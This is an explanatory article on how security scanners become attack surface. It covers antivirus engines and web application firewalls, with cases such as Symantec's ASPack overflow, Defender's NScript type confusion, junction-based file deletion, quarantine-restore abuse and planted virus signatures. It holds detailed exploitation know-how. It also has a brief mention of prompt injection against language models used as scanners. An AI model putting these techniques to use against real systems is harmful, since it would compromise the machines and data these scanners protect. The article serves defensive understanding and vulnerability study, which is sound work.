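# Security scanners as attack surface: antivirus engines, web application firewalls and language models that inspect input

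## What does a security scanner do, and why does that make it a target?

A security scanner is a program that inspects possibly hostile input to protect another system. Antivirus engines inspect files, mail filters inspect messages, intrusion detectors inspect network traffic, and web application firewalls (WAFs) inspect the requests that reach a website. More recently, developers have also used language models to inspect input. Scanners are very common. Windows comes with one, Microsoft Defender Antivirus, and Microsoft says it blocks five billion threats on devices a month.

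Scanning is itself risky because the scanner is often the first program to read input that somebody wrote to cause harm. If the scanner's code contains a mistake, or if an attacker can make it use its powers on the wrong file, the program that should protect the system gives the attacker a way in. Most of the known cases come from antivirus engines and WAFs, but they are relevant to any complex component that checks what goes into a valuable system. Following one piece of input through each of these two scanners shows where the risk comes from.

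### An email attachment in an antivirus engine

An email might arrive with an attachment called invoice.zip that contains a Windows program. The program's author has packed it, meaning that the harmful code is compressed or scrambled and becomes readable only when the program runs. Windows Defender is a good example of a scanner because outsiders know fairly well how it works. Bulazel ranks it among the easiest antivirus programs to analyse in *Inside the Emulator of Windows Defender*, partly because Microsoft published the engine's debugging symbols, which name its functions.

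Scanning begins in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When the mail program saves the attachment, Windows passes the operation through a stack of drivers, including Defender's WdFilter. According to a description on OSNews, WdFilter is a minifilter, a driver that attaches to the file system and runs its own code before and after file operations. With real-time scanning on, an antivirus program can pick up a file even before it reaches the disk, according to a Packt chapter on antivirus internals. The scan can therefore happen without the user opening or even noticing the attachment.

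The content then goes to the engine itself, a library called mpengine.dll, which Bulazel measured at eleven megabytes and 45 thousand functions. The engine first identifies the file type. It can't rely on the file name, because the sender chose it, so it checks the content. A ZIP archive normally starts with the letters PK, and a Windows program with MZ. The type determines which code runs next. Microsoft lists separate machine-learning models for Windows programs, PowerShell scripts, Office macros, JavaScript and PDF files, among others.

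Our file is an archive, so it goes to an unpacker, scanner code that decompresses archives and executables so that the engine can check their contents. Those contents may be another archive, which must be unpacked and checked too. *Reverse Engineering Deep Dive*, a researcher's reconstruction of Defender, describes three stages whose output can go back through the entire pipeline.

Opening the ZIP gives the engine the program, but the harmful code is still hidden because its author packed it separately. Engines include unpackers for many known packing methods, but malware authors keep inventing new methods. Emulation is a more general solution, in which the engine lets the program unpack itself inside an imitation computer. Bulazel describes three parts of this imitation: one imitates the processor and executes the program's instructions, another imitates the operating system, and a third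 supplies surroundings such as user names, files and registry entries. The imitation is unrealistic in places. For example, a program that requests the computer's name always receives "HAL9TH", so malware can check for this name and stay harmless during the scan.

Simple requests of that sort run entirely inside the imitation. For more complex ones, such as those that work with files or create threads, the emulator has 119 functions in native code, which runs on the real processor as part of the engine. A hostile program can therefore pass data it chooses to these functions while the engine is still examining the program.

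After emulation, the scanner can compare the readable code with known viruses. HelpSystems' *How does the Trellix virus scanning engine work?* defines a virus signature as a sequence of characters that uniquely identifies the virus, such as a fragment of its code or a message it displays. To find a simple virus, the engine starts from a known place in the file and often needs to search only a small part of it. Encryption defeats this search, which is why so many steps come before it. Defender also runs nine engines on the file before emulation, so it can catch a known, undisguised virus without emulating it.

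Besides checking signatures, Defender uses heuristic rules to look for traits similar to those of known malware, and runs small models on the computer that give a result within milliseconds. If the file is still unfamiliar, Defender sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers. It can keep a suspicious file from running until the servers reply, usually within seconds.

Finally, the antivirus program deletes the file, moves it to quarantine (a store from which nothing runs) or disinfects it by cutting the virus out and restoring the original program. All three actions change files that may belong to somebody else, so the scanner needs permission to change files anywhere on the disk.

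### A web request in a WAF

Now suppose a visitor to an online shop types database code into the user-name box of the login form. This attack, called SQL injection, works if the shop's software pastes the text into a database command and runs it. The shop uses ModSecurity, an open-source WAF engine, with the free OWASP CRS rules. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* describes them as generic attack detection with a minimum of false alarms. The WAF blocks requests that match these rules and lets the rest through. The opposite approach, which MDSec's *When WAFs Go Awry* calls the positive model, admits only traffic that fits criteria set in advance.

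The request reaches the WAF before it reaches the shop's software. According to ModSecurity's *Reference Manual (v3.x)*, the engine can run inside the web server or on a reverse proxy, a machine that receives traffic on behalf of other servers. The engine works in five phases: request headers, request body, response headers, response body and logging. The headers describe the request, and the body carries what the visitor typed.

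A request body arrives as a string of bytes, and the WAF has to find the user name in it. ModSecurity has four body parsers, two for different kinds of web form, one for JSON and one for XML. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity Request Body Parsing* explains that at most one of them runs on any request. The choice depends on the Content-Type header, which the sender sets.

The next step is decoding. Web forms can write an apostrophe as %27, which a rule that searches for apostrophes would miss. Rules can therefore call transformation functions, which decode the text or, for instance, convert it to lower case. According to LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week*, ModSecurity never alters the input itself but transforms a copy and matches the rule against that. The WAF thus checks its own interpretation of the request, while the shop's software works from the original. A difference between how the scanner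 and the protected program interpret the same bytes is called a parsing discrepancy.

Then the rules run. One of the simpler ones matches if the Content-Length header, which gives the size of the body, contains anything but digits. A match adds points to a running total rather than blocking the request directly. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* lists 5 points for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. Once all the request rules have run, the WAF denies the request if the total is at or above a threshold, which is 5 by default. According to a guide to the current version 4 by OWASP CRS (2026), the points have stayed the same since version 3.

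More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so our visitor's request could easily collect 15 or 20 points. A rarer attack may match a single rule and score exactly 5, which is why the project warns against a higher threshold. Cloudflare, which runs WAFs for other companies' websites, however, sets the threshold for these rules at 40 by default. If each critical rule still counts for 5 points, a request has to match eight of them before this check stops it. Cloudflare sets the threshold this high to avoid false alarms. Even at its strictest setting, 25, ordinary file uploads may trigger a block.

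The WAF then checks the reply from the shop's server in a second round, with a threshold of 4. By then the server has already handled the request, so the WAF can only withhold the reply.

### What puts the scanner at risk

Neither sender needed permission. The first needed only an email address, and the second had no account at the shop. A program's attack surface is all the code that an attacker's input can reach. For invoice.zip, this includes the ZIP unpacker and the emulator, but not the settings window. The sender also has a lot of influence over which code runs. A file that looks like a ZIP archive goes to the ZIP unpacker, and under the usual rules a Content-Type header that names XML switches on the XML parser. An attacker who knows of a bug in a rarely used part of the scanner can therefore write input that reaches that part directly.

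An antivirus engine has a large attack surface because it handles so many file formats. Each format needs a parser, which is code that turns raw bytes into the structure they represent. A PDF parser, for example, turns a file into pages, fonts and images. Most applications need parsers only for the few formats they work with, but an antivirus engine needs them for any format that might carry harm, including those no other program on the computer can open. Stevens (2018) wrote in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that "A lot of code means many potential bugs", and he rated exploitable bugs in a process with high privileges as a high risk.

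Privilege is what the operating system allows a program to do. On Windows, for example, a program that runs under the SYSTEM account can replace files that belong to any user. Defender's engine ran under that account when Bulazel examined it. He pointed out that a flaw in any of the 119 native functions could therefore let a file break out of the emulator and run its own commands as SYSTEM, inside a process that the antivirus program was unlikely to flag. Microsoft wrote in October 2018 that Defender needs high privileges to inspect the whole system, and that "this makes it a candidate for attacks".

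Such a scanner becomes part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure can break the security of the whole system. This set includes the Windows kernel but not a calculator program. Installing an antivirus engine with SYSTEM rights therefore adds millions of bytes of code to the trusted computing base, and that code processes files from untrusted sources.

One remedy is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do even after an attacker takes it over. In the 2018 announcement, Microsoft introduced one for Defender, at first for people who test early versions of Windows. A separate process with low privileges, MsMpEngCP.exe, scans untrusted input and opens archives, so an attacker who takes over this process with a hostile ZIP file still has to escape from it to reach the rest of the system. The sandbox reduces the amount of code that handles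 hostile input with high privileges, but some of the scanner's powers have to remain outside it. Microsoft kept disinfection in the privileged part because it worried that an attacker in control of the sandbox could otherwise use disinfection to rewrite a program in unexpected ways.

A WAF's position in the network matters more than the account it runs under. On a reverse proxy, one copy of ModSecurity can protect any number of web servers, and every request to them passes through it, including any passwords. If it stops, all of those sites are affected. According to the manual, one advantage of running the engine inside the web server instead is that it adds no new point of failure to the network, though each server then needs its own copy.

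Whoever sets up a scanner also has to decide what happens when it stops working or cannot finish. It can fail open, letting everything pass, or fail closed, letting nothing pass. An attacker who can overload the scanner can get past it if it fails open, or shut out legitimate users if it fails closed. ModSecurity offers a similar choice for oversized request bodies. By default, it rejects a body above the size limit with error code 413 (ModSecurity, 2026). Under the alternative setting, ProcessPartial, it inspects the body up to the limit and lets the rest through unread. In the project's own demonstration, with a limit of 400 bytes, a rule caught the word "attack" when the file containing it came first in an upload, but missed it when that file came last. ModSecurity's recommended configuration rejects requests whose bodies the engine fails to process.

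### Four kinds of failure

In a takeover, the input being inspected makes the scanner run the attacker's commands. For language models, the nearest equivalent begins with prompt injection, which is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. In a misuse of powers, the scanner works as designed, but an attacker causes it to delete, move or restore the wrong file. In a bypass, the scanner classifies harmful input as harmless and lets it through. In an outage, the scanner crashes, stalls or blocks legitimate use, which can happen without an attacker.

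The four problems need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after a takeover but doesn't help against a bypass. Failing closed prevents some bypasses but causes more outages.

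## How can a file take over the antivirus program that scans it?

A file can take over an antivirus program in two ways. It can exploit a mistake in a parser or unpacker to overwrite the scanner's memory, which lets the attacker choose the instructions the processor runs next. It can also escape the scanner's control when the scanner runs part of it to see what it does. Researchers have demonstrated both in widely used products. Most of the known flaws are memory errors, and Microsoft fixed another in its own engine in May 2026.

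### Memory errors in unpackers and parsers

Symantec's antivirus software, sold to companies under the Symantec name and to consumers as Norton, provides a simple example. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, described a mistake in Symantec's unpacker for programs compressed with ASPack, a commercial tool. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2016-2208.

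A Windows program starts with headers that describe the rest of the file. One field, SizeOfImage, gives the amount of memory the program takes up once loaded. Another, SizeOfRawData, gives the number of bytes that one section of the program takes up in the file. Symantec's unpacker used SizeOfImage to reserve a buffer, a temporary block of memory, and then copied all the section's data into it. In a normal file, a section is smaller than the whole program, so the data fits. But whoever writes the file chooses both numbers, and the unpacker never checked that the data would fit.

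Suppose SizeOfImage is 4,096 and the section holds 10,000 bytes. The unpacker reserves 4,096 bytes and copies 10,000. Even if the copy starts at the beginning of the buffer, the last 5,904 bytes overwrite whatever the program keeps after it. This is a buffer overflow. That memory may contain the addresses of functions that the program will call later. If the attacker's bytes replace one of those addresses, the next call that uses it goes to an address the attacker chose. This overflow was especially convenient for an attacker because the file determined the size of the buffer and the position, length and contents of the copy.

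The damage an overflow can do depends on where the code runs. On Linux and macOS, Symantec's unpacker ran in a process with root rights, the highest an account can have there. On Windows, Symantec ran its unpackers inside the kernel, where its filter driver already intercepted file operations much as Defender's WdFilter does. An overflow in an ordinary process damages that process's own memory and gives the attacker only its rights, but an overflow in the kernel can overwrite data the whole computer depends on.

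An attacker only had to email the victim the file or a link to it. As in Defender, the filter driver started the scan as soon as the mail program saved the message, so the victim didn't have to open anything. Ormandy called the flaw wormable, meaning that a hostile program could use it to spread between computers without any human action. Symantec used the same core engine in all its products, including those that protected mail servers and shared document stores. Some of these products could not update themselves, so administrators had to install the fix.

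Ormandy found another flaw in the same engine, which a file could exploit by triggering stricter checks on itself. A PowerPoint file stores its contents as a long series of records, which Symantec's engine read through a cache. Certain combinations of odd-sized records made the engine miscalculate the length of a read and write past the end of a buffer. At first this seemed to work only under "Aggressive", the strictest of three settings for heuristic checks, and few attackers could count on that setting. The default, "Automatic", adds checks when a file seems to need them. In a collection of PowerPoint files, Ormandy found a few that made the engine switch to the strictest checks by itself, and he copied the responsible part into his test file. His attack then worked every time under default settings, because the extra checks exposed more of the scanner's code to it.

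The scan service also restarted automatically after a crash. Windows normally loads a program's code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker has to guess where it is, and a wrong guess crashes the program. Ormandy expected that an attacker could keep guessing because the service always restarted, although he found a more reliable method.

Some of the vulnerable code in Symantec's library for taking files apart came from two open-source projects, libmspack and unrarsrc, which decompress Microsoft formats and RAR archives. Symantec had not updated this code for at least seven years. In that time, other people had published dozens of vulnerabilities that also affected Symantec's copy, along with working attacks for some of them. An attacker could therefore find vulnerabilities in Symantec's copy by looking up what the open-source projects had fixed since Symantec last copied their code. Symantec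 confirmed that it had fallen behind on updates.

Kaspersky's engine had a comparable flaw in 2015, which was easier to exploit because standard protections were missing. Ormandy found it by fuzzing, which means giving a program large numbers of damaged files and watching for crashes. The flaw was in the unpacker for Thinstall containers, which wrap an application to make it easier to distribute. This overflow was on the stack, the area of memory that holds, among other data, the address a program returns to when a function ends. Microsoft's compiler has long added a check by default that detects a damaged stack before the function returns, but Kaspersky had built its engine without it. Kaspersky did use unpredictable addresses for its code, but it also created areas of memory at predictable addresses in which code could run, and an attacker could jump to these.

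With these weaknesses, he got the engine to run his own program as SYSTEM. The attack worked even though his test file had the extension .txt. He had sent Kaspersky dozens of reports of flaws, and he said any of these flaws could lead to a complete takeover of a user's computer. Some were in the code that handles Android programs, Windows help files and two other packing tools. He praised Kaspersky's "record breaking response times" for its quick fix of the Thinstall flaw.

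Flaws of this kind also occur in code that does check lengths. *Owning Anti-Virus*, a conference talk by Alex Wheeler and Mehta (2005) about flaws they had found in antivirus engines, lists several checks that fail. In one, the program reads a length from the file and adds 24 bytes for its own use before it reserves memory. It stores the result in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. If the file gives exactly that length, the sum is too large for 32 bits and starts again from zero, which leaves 23. The program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read more than four billion bytes into them.

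In another example, the program counts the characters of a text correctly but keeps only the last 16 bits of the count. A count of 70,000 becomes 4,464, so the buffer is again far too small. In a third, the program rejects any length greater than 64, but a file that gives its length as minus one passes the check. The copying instruction treats every length as non-negative, so it interprets the same bits as an enormous length. This code works for every normal file, so a programmer who tests the scanner only with normal files will never notice the mistakes.

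### Scanners that run what they inspect

An attacker could run commands on FireEye's appliance without exploiting a memory error. Companies connected the device where their internal network met the internet. It received a copy of all the traffic, extracted files from emails and downloads, and checked them. Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich examined one in 2015.

The device passed each type of file to a small helper program, and several of these helpers used open-source tools. The helper for Java archives used JODE, a decompiler that translates compiled Java programs back into readable source code. The helper then searched that code for suspicious patterns, such as calls to certain Java functions that run scripts.

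Some Java programs contain scrambled text and a function that restores it when the program runs. To recover this text, JODE used a simple virtual machine to run any function that appeared to restore it, then put the result into the source code. The two researchers built a Java file with a function that passed JODE's check but used Java to start another program. When they sent the file across the test network, the FireEye device ran their command.

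The device had a safer place to run suspicious files, a later stage that ran them in monitored virtual machines and recorded what they did. JODE belonged to the earlier stage, static analysis, in which a scanner is supposed to examine a file without running it. A decompiler normally only translates code, so a design reviewer could easily overlook that this one also ran code. Ormandy became suspicious only when he read JODE's source code. He then confirmed that the feature was switched on in the copy from the device.

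The recipient didn't need to read the email that carried the file. The researchers' commands first ran under a limited account, which could already read sensitive network data. A further step, which one of them described as very simple, gave them full control. An attacker with full control could have read employees' emails and passwords, and could also have changed traffic on devices configured to block it. FireEye sent customers a temporary protection within hours and fixed the decompiler flaw within two days, but asked for more time to repair the weakness that gave full control.

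Microsoft's engine also ran code from the files it inspected, but an attacker also needed a memory error to take it over. The Project Zero report on CVE-2017-0290, archived on Exploit-DB, describes a component called NScript that runs anything resembling JavaScript to see what it does. It has the same purpose as the emulator for Windows programs that Bulazel analysed. NScript imitates a web browser, for example by returning "www.myserver.com" as the name of the current website. In 2017 it ran by default on every current version of Windows, as SYSTEM and without a sandbox.

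The mistake was in how the engine handled JavaScript's error objects, whose message is normally text. At one point the engine needed the message's length but did not check that the message was text, so a script could put a number there instead. The engine then treated the number as a memory address, looked for a function at that address and called it. By choosing the number, the script's author could influence which code the engine ran next. This is called type confusion because the program handles one type of data as though it were another. Scripts suit this kind of attack well because they can calculate and prepare data in memory while the engine runs them.

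An attacker could deliver the script in an unread email or through a website that the victim visited, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), a warning from the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions. An attacker could also upload it to a website that accepts files from users, and the engine on the web server would scan it there. If real-time scanning was off, the attack would still work at the next scheduled scan. The affected systems ranged from Windows 7 to Windows 10 and included several server versions, according to the US National Vulnerability Database.

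Another scanner in front of the computer would not have helped much. Microsoft's engine unpacked archives nested to any depth and supported formats as obscure as ZOO, from the Amiga home computer. A network filter could recognise every disguised version of the attack only if it supported the same formats, which would give it a similarly large attack surface. Project Zero therefore advised administrators to install the fix as soon as possible. CERT-EU dates the discovery to Saturday, 6 May 2017, and Microsoft's emergency update to the following Monday. Most computers received the update automatically within 48 hours. Microsoft added a sandbox to Defender almost a year and a half later.

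### How many engines have such flaws?

The cases so far come from researchers who chose a well-known product and found a serious flaw in it. Several people have also examined many engines at once, but their headline numbers are harder to compare than they seem.

Most antivirus vendors keep their source code secret, so Wheeler and Mehta (2005) used binary auditing, which means reading the machine code. They followed the data from where the engine reads a file to where it reserves or copies memory. *0wning Antivirus*, the European version of their talk, presented flaws in products from Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro and F-Secure. The American version added Computer Associates, Sophos and the open-source engine ClamAV. In all seven cases, an attacker could take control of the system remotely, without any action by the user. Trend Micro's flaw was in the kernel, as was a Symantec flaw eleven years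 later.

The seven vulnerable products are weak evidence about the whole market because the two researchers reported only the products in which they found flaws. Seven out of eight would be alarming, but seven out of forty would be much less so. The fact that Trend Micro and F-Secure made the same mistake in unrelated code is more revealing. Both failed to check the length of a file name in ARJ archives properly. Morgenstern, Marx and Landesman (2005) concluded in *Insecurity in Security Software* that someone who finds an error in one product will probably find similar ones in its competitors.

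In CRN's *Hackers Looking Hard For Anti-virus Software Vulnerabilities*, Mehta blamed the flaws in antivirus software on the complexity of its task, such as decompressing so many formats, rather than on carelessness. He called the software "better than average" for security. The later cases support him only in part. Parsing dozens of formats without a mistake is extremely difficult, but Symantec could have updated the open-source code it used, and Kaspersky could have left its compiler's protection on.

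The number of antivirus vulnerabilities recorded in public databases rose steeply during those years. Xue (2008), in *Attacking Antivirus*, counted 9 in the US national database for 2004, 44 for 2005, 52 for 2006 and 60 for 2007. These figures include flaws that do not involve scanned files, such as weak file permissions and faulty browser components. The increase may also have come from greater interest in the subject, since a flaw enters the database only after somebody has looked for it. Morgenstern and colleagues quote the Yankee Group, a market research firm, which counted 77 flaws disclosed between the start of 2004 and May 2005 in all kinds of security products, including firewalls.

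Xue found 49 entries for ClamAV, a large number for one engine, but this may reflect how closely people examined ClamAV more than how good its code was. It was the only engine whose source code anybody could read, and Xue recommended it to researchers for that reason. He wrote that most of the flaws were in the code that decompresses programs and other data.

He also explained why fuzzing an antivirus engine takes so little effort. The researcher collects sample files in every format the engine supports and writes a small program that replaces some of their bytes with extreme values. The researcher then puts the altered files in a folder, attaches a debugger to the scanner to show where it crashes, and starts a normal scan. A browser or media player has to be restarted for every test file, but a virus scanner works through the whole folder on its own, so the scan can run overnight. The difficult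 part is finding out afterwards which crashes an attacker could exploit.

The largest count of antivirus vulnerabilities comes from the German security company n.runs, but there are good reasons to be cautious about it. In a statement from late 2007, published as Help Net Security's *Vulnerabilities in Anti-Virus Software*, n.runs claimed that it and other experts had found about 800 vulnerabilities in antivirus products within a few months, and that every virus scanner on the market had at least one highly critical flaw. A news report copied to the TechPowerUp forum credits two of the company's researchers, Thierry Zoller and Sergio Alvarez, with far fewer, more than 80 parser bugs in two years. Dark Reading's *Researchers* puts their total in the hundreds, but that includes both flaws that let an attacker run code and flaws that only let malware through undetected. The company published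 no list of the 800 flaws with its statement. The statement also promoted aps-AV, a product meant to deal with the weaknesses of antivirus engines, so the company had a commercial interest in a high number.

A file that exploits a memory error in a scanner takes effect while the scanner is reading it, so nobody has to open it. Some vendors disputed the danger at the time. Randy Abrams of the antivirus company ESET told Dark Reading that the threat was "largely overblown", because malware inside an archive can do nothing until somebody runs it. That is true of ordinary malware, and Abrams accepted that an attack on the scanner itself was possible in theory. Nine years later, Ormandy named ESET as one of the companies whose unpackers or emulators Project Zero had found to be vulnerable.

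McAfee replied that the number of flaws in its own products seemed to have peaked in 2005. In response, n.runs listed nine reports that McAfee had received but not yet resolved, the oldest from February 2006. These flaws were missing from public databases because n.runs published nothing until the vendor had a fix. Other vendors probably have unpublished flaws too, so the yearly totals leave out an unknown number of reported flaws.

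Independently of its numbers, n.runs argued that scanning with several antivirus engines adds risk. Many companies sent each email through several engines in a row, hoping that one would catch what the others missed. This improves detection, but each engine has its own parsers, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. If three engines support the same format, there are three separate parsers for it, any of which may contain a mistake. The company still considered antivirus software necessary, even with several engines, but wanted its customers to account for the added risk when they designed their networks.

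Of these surveys, only *Breaking antivirus software* (Koret, 2014) gives a usable estimate of the share of antivirus products with vulnerabilities. Koret tested about 17 engines or products and found vulnerabilities in 14 of them, roughly 80 percent, mostly within the first two months. The sample was not random, because he chose what to test. His count also includes local vulnerabilities, which help only an attacker who can already run programs on the computer, so the share of engines that a hostile file could take over may be lower. But he was working alone in his spare time, so he probably missed some flaws, possibly including some in the three remaining products.

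Project Zero concentrated on popular products, since a flaw there affects the most people. Ormandy said that he and his colleagues had already attacked products from several vendors, including ESET, Kaspersky, Sophos and Avast, by the time they published the FireEye flaw. He had written two papers about Sophos in 2011 and 2012. For Kaspersky, he fuzzed the product and reviewed its design, and he found serious problems in parts that had little to do with unpacking, such as its browser integration.

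The products in the surveys are also not independent, because some share an engine. Several vendors and large internet providers used the Computer Associates engine, and ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's. One flaw in a shared engine can therefore make many products vulnerable at once. This evidence can't support an estimate as precise as 80 percent for all antivirus software, but it does show that a skilled person who examined a major engine between 2005 and 2016 could expect to find a serious flaw within weeks or months.

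### Flaws found in 2026

Memory errors of this type still occur. On 19 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-45584, a heap-based buffer overflow in the engine that Defender uses. Symantec's ASPack flaw was also an overflow in the heap, the part of memory from which a program reserves buffers while it runs. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45584* (2026), an attacker can exploit the Defender flaw over a network without an account on the computer or any action by the user. The flaw's severity score is 8.1 out of 10, and Microsoft rates it critical.

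It would probably be harder to use than the flaws from 2015 to 2017. STAR Labs lists the attack complexity as high, meaning success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 20 May and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45584 (GCVE-0-2026-45584)* (2026), a vulnerability record from Luxembourg's computer emergency team. A statistical forecast from June put the probability of exploitation within 30 days at just under one percent.

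The public description is one sentence long and does not name a file format, so it is unclear which parser contained the error and whether the attacker's code would run inside Defender's sandbox or in the privileged part of the engine. The flaw's age is also uncertain. CIRCL lists every engine version from 1.1.0.0 as affected, while *CVE-2026-45584* (2026), the record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, starts with version 1.1.26030.3008, the last one before the fix.

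Version 1.1.26040.8 of the engine fixed this flaw, and Defender installs new versions automatically by default. That version also fixed a different kind of flaw that attackers were already exploiting to gain SYSTEM rights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026).

Microsoft's engine has had at least one more such flaw. Action1's *CVE-2026-55012* describes an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space available) accompanied by a heap overflow, as in the 2005 example of the 24 extra bytes. This flaw has a slightly lower score, 7.8, because the attack requires the victim to interact with the malicious content.

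## How are an antivirus program's own powers turned against the computer?

An attacker can do serious damage with an antivirus program even if it contains no memory errors. The program can change files almost anywhere on the disk, so the attacker only needs to make it misidentify a file. An attacker who can already run programs on the computer under an ordinary account can change where a file's path leads after the scanner has checked the file. An attacker can also plant a virus signature in a harmless file, sometimes remotely, so that the scanner treats the file as malware.

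### The gap between check and action

Suppose an attacker controls the account of a user called Ann, perhaps because she opened a malicious attachment. Ann can change anything in her own folders but can't delete anything in C:\Records, which belongs to the administrator and contains a file called notes.txt.

The attacker creates the folder C:\Users\Ann\Box and saves another file called notes.txt in it. This one contains the EICAR test string, a harmless line of text that antivirus programs report as malware so that people can test the programs. The scanner reads C:\Users\Ann\Box\notes.txt, recognises the string and prepares to delete the file.

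Just before the deletion, the attacker replaces the folder Box with a directory junction of the same name. A junction is a file system entry that forwards requests for one folder to another, and this one leads to C:\Records. When the scanner tries to delete C:\Users\Ann\Box\notes.txt, Windows follows the junction to C:\Records\notes.txt and checks whether the program making the request has permission to delete that file. Ann's account doesn't have permission, but the scanner runs as SYSTEM, which does, so Windows deletes the administrator's file.

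This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a kind of race condition, because the attacker has to make the switch between two steps of another program. Vulnerability databases also have a category called link following, for programs that open a path without checking where its links lead. The scanner in the example classified the file correctly but relied on a path that Ann could change to identify it.

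A scanner can avoid this by opening the file once, then checking and deleting that opened file, which stays the same whatever happens to its path. It can also refuse to follow links in folders that ordinary users control, or delete the file with the user's rights instead of its own. Using the user's rights, however, would prevent the scanner from removing malware from places the user isn't allowed to change.

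### One flaw in 28 products

RACK911 Labs' *Exploiting (Almost) Every Antivirus Software*, published in spring 2020, describes attacks of this kind on products for Windows, macOS and Linux. The testers gave a file containing the EICAR string the same name as the file they wanted to destroy, waited for the scanner to react and then replaced the test file's folder with a link. On Windows they used junctions, which any user can create. On macOS and Linux they used symbolic links, which any user can create there and which can point to files as well as folders.

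The only difficulty was timing, since a switch one second too early or too late failed. Kaspersky's product for macOS left a six-to-eight-second gap between detection and clean-up. With some other products, the testers didn't need to know the gap because they could repeat the attempt in a loop until it worked.

The testers made McAfee's Windows product delete one of its own libraries, and ESET's Linux product delete the system's list of user accounts. On Windows they could not delete files that were in use, although some products removed such files at the next restart. The tests focused on destroying files, but in a few cases the testers also saw the antivirus program change files' permissions or ownership, which they believed could have given an attacker higher privileges.

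The published list contains 28 products from 16 brands: 12 for Windows, nine for macOS and seven for Linux. The vendors confirmed all the flaws. The list leaves out products that passed, so it doesn't give a failure rate, and some of the listed products share technology. But RACK911 Labs later added that every lesser-known product people had asked about was also vulnerable, which suggests that few vendors had avoided the problem.

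That result is more uniform than the results of Koret's 2014 survey. A plausible reason is that most of the industry had assumed that a path still leads to the same file a few seconds after the scan. A memory error, by contrast, is a mistake in one parser that a competitor's may not contain.

RACK911 Labs began notifying vendors in autumn 2018 and gave each at least six months before it published. Most had fixed their products by then, but the company complained of a "constant lack of updates" and of vendors that showed no urgency about the flaws. By 24 April 2020 almost all had released fixes, and the company expected the rest to follow soon because of the press coverage. It advised vendors to run file operations with the lowest possible rights in folders that users can change.

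### Restoring a file to the wrong place

Deleting a file can ruin a computer, but it doesn't usually give the attacker control. Restoring a file from quarantine is more dangerous because the attacker can choose what the file contains. Florian Bogner published an attack that does this in November 2017 under the name AVGater. The attacker lets the scanner quarantine a file, redirects the file's original folder to one the attacker can't write to, and then has the scanner restore the file there. If a Windows service later loads the file as part of its own code, the attacker's commands run with the service's rights.

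Researchers at Silent Signal independently had the same idea. *Bare Knuckled Antivirus Breaking* (2018) describes how they used quarantine in Bitdefender's antivirus program to overwrite a library belonging to BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption. Administrators can allow only privileged users to restore files, but the researchers showed that this may not help, because in many products only the component running under the user's own account enforced the restriction. Antivirus programs have a self-defence feature that is supposed to stop other programs from tampering with this component. The researchers bypassed it in every product they tested and could then re-enable the restore button. In all, they gained higher privileges through six products from three vendors.

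Kaspersky fixed the flaw in its home products in December 2017. Bitdefender changed some of its code, but Silent Signal could still attack its Total Security product in June 2018. The researchers also demonstrated the flaw in a version of Symantec's business product, contrary to what Symantec had stated. Later versions of that product stopped the attack by restoring files with the rights of the user who requests it. The scanner can then write only where that user can, so an attacker gains nothing by redirecting the folder.

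### Planting a virus signature in good data

A scanner can also mistake a harmless file for a malicious one. When it finds a signature, it may not check whether the bytes belong to a working virus, so anyone who can get those bytes into a harmless file may be able to make the scanner delete it or block access to it.

In 2014, Microsoft Security Essentials identified Bitcoin users' copies of the blockchain as malware and removed them. The blockchain is the shared record of all Bitcoin transactions, and every full participant stores a copy. Each transaction can carry a small amount of arbitrary data, and the blockchain had come to contain the signature of Stoned, a DOS-era virus. It is unclear who put the signature there or whether they meant to cause harm.

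In their 2017 conference paper *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues showed how an attacker could find suitable signatures without studying the scanner's code. They divided a known malware file into parts, inverted every bit in one part and scanned the result. If the scanner still detected the file, they could ignore that part. If it didn't, the part contained bytes the signature depended on, so they divided it further and repeated the test until they reached single bytes. They then compared the results for several files that the scanner had given the same virus name and merged them into one signature.

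A signature is useless for this purpose if it is a hash, a number calculated from the whole file, because in practice no other file will produce the same number. But across four commercial products, a few simple byte patterns could approximate 38 percent of the signatures that the researchers derived. Some of these patterns matched only pieces of text or traces of a packing tool, which had little to do with what the malware did.

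The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's disk, because many programs save text that strangers send them. A server may record every failed login with its user name, so someone guessing passwords can enter a signature as the user name and hope that the scanner deletes the log. Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated this attack and two others, one that deleted a user's emails and one that deleted a browser's cookies. Some mail programs keep a whole folder of messages in one file, so a single message containing a signature could lead the scanner to delete the entire folder.

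Only 8 percent of these signatures triggered more than one of the four products, so an attacker has to know or guess which scanner the victim uses. But a company that scans email with one brand and its desktop computers with another gets less protection than it might expect, because the mail scanner will probably let the planted signature through and the desktop scanner will then react to it.

Vendors can reduce the danger by tying a signature to its context, for instance by requiring the bytes to appear at a certain place in a Windows program. A log or mailbox containing those bytes would then not match. Longer, more specific signatures also help, though they are more likely to miss new variants of the malware.

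### Microsoft Defender in 2026

Flaws in how Microsoft Defender handles files became public repeatedly in 2026. One researcher, known as Nightmare Eclipse, disclosed most of them by publishing working attack programs before Microsoft had a fix. Kovacs (2026) identifies him in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany. Maruccia reports in *Researchers warn Microsoft Defender vulnerability is already being exploited* that he said he released the first program because Microsoft's security team would not treat the flaw as significant.

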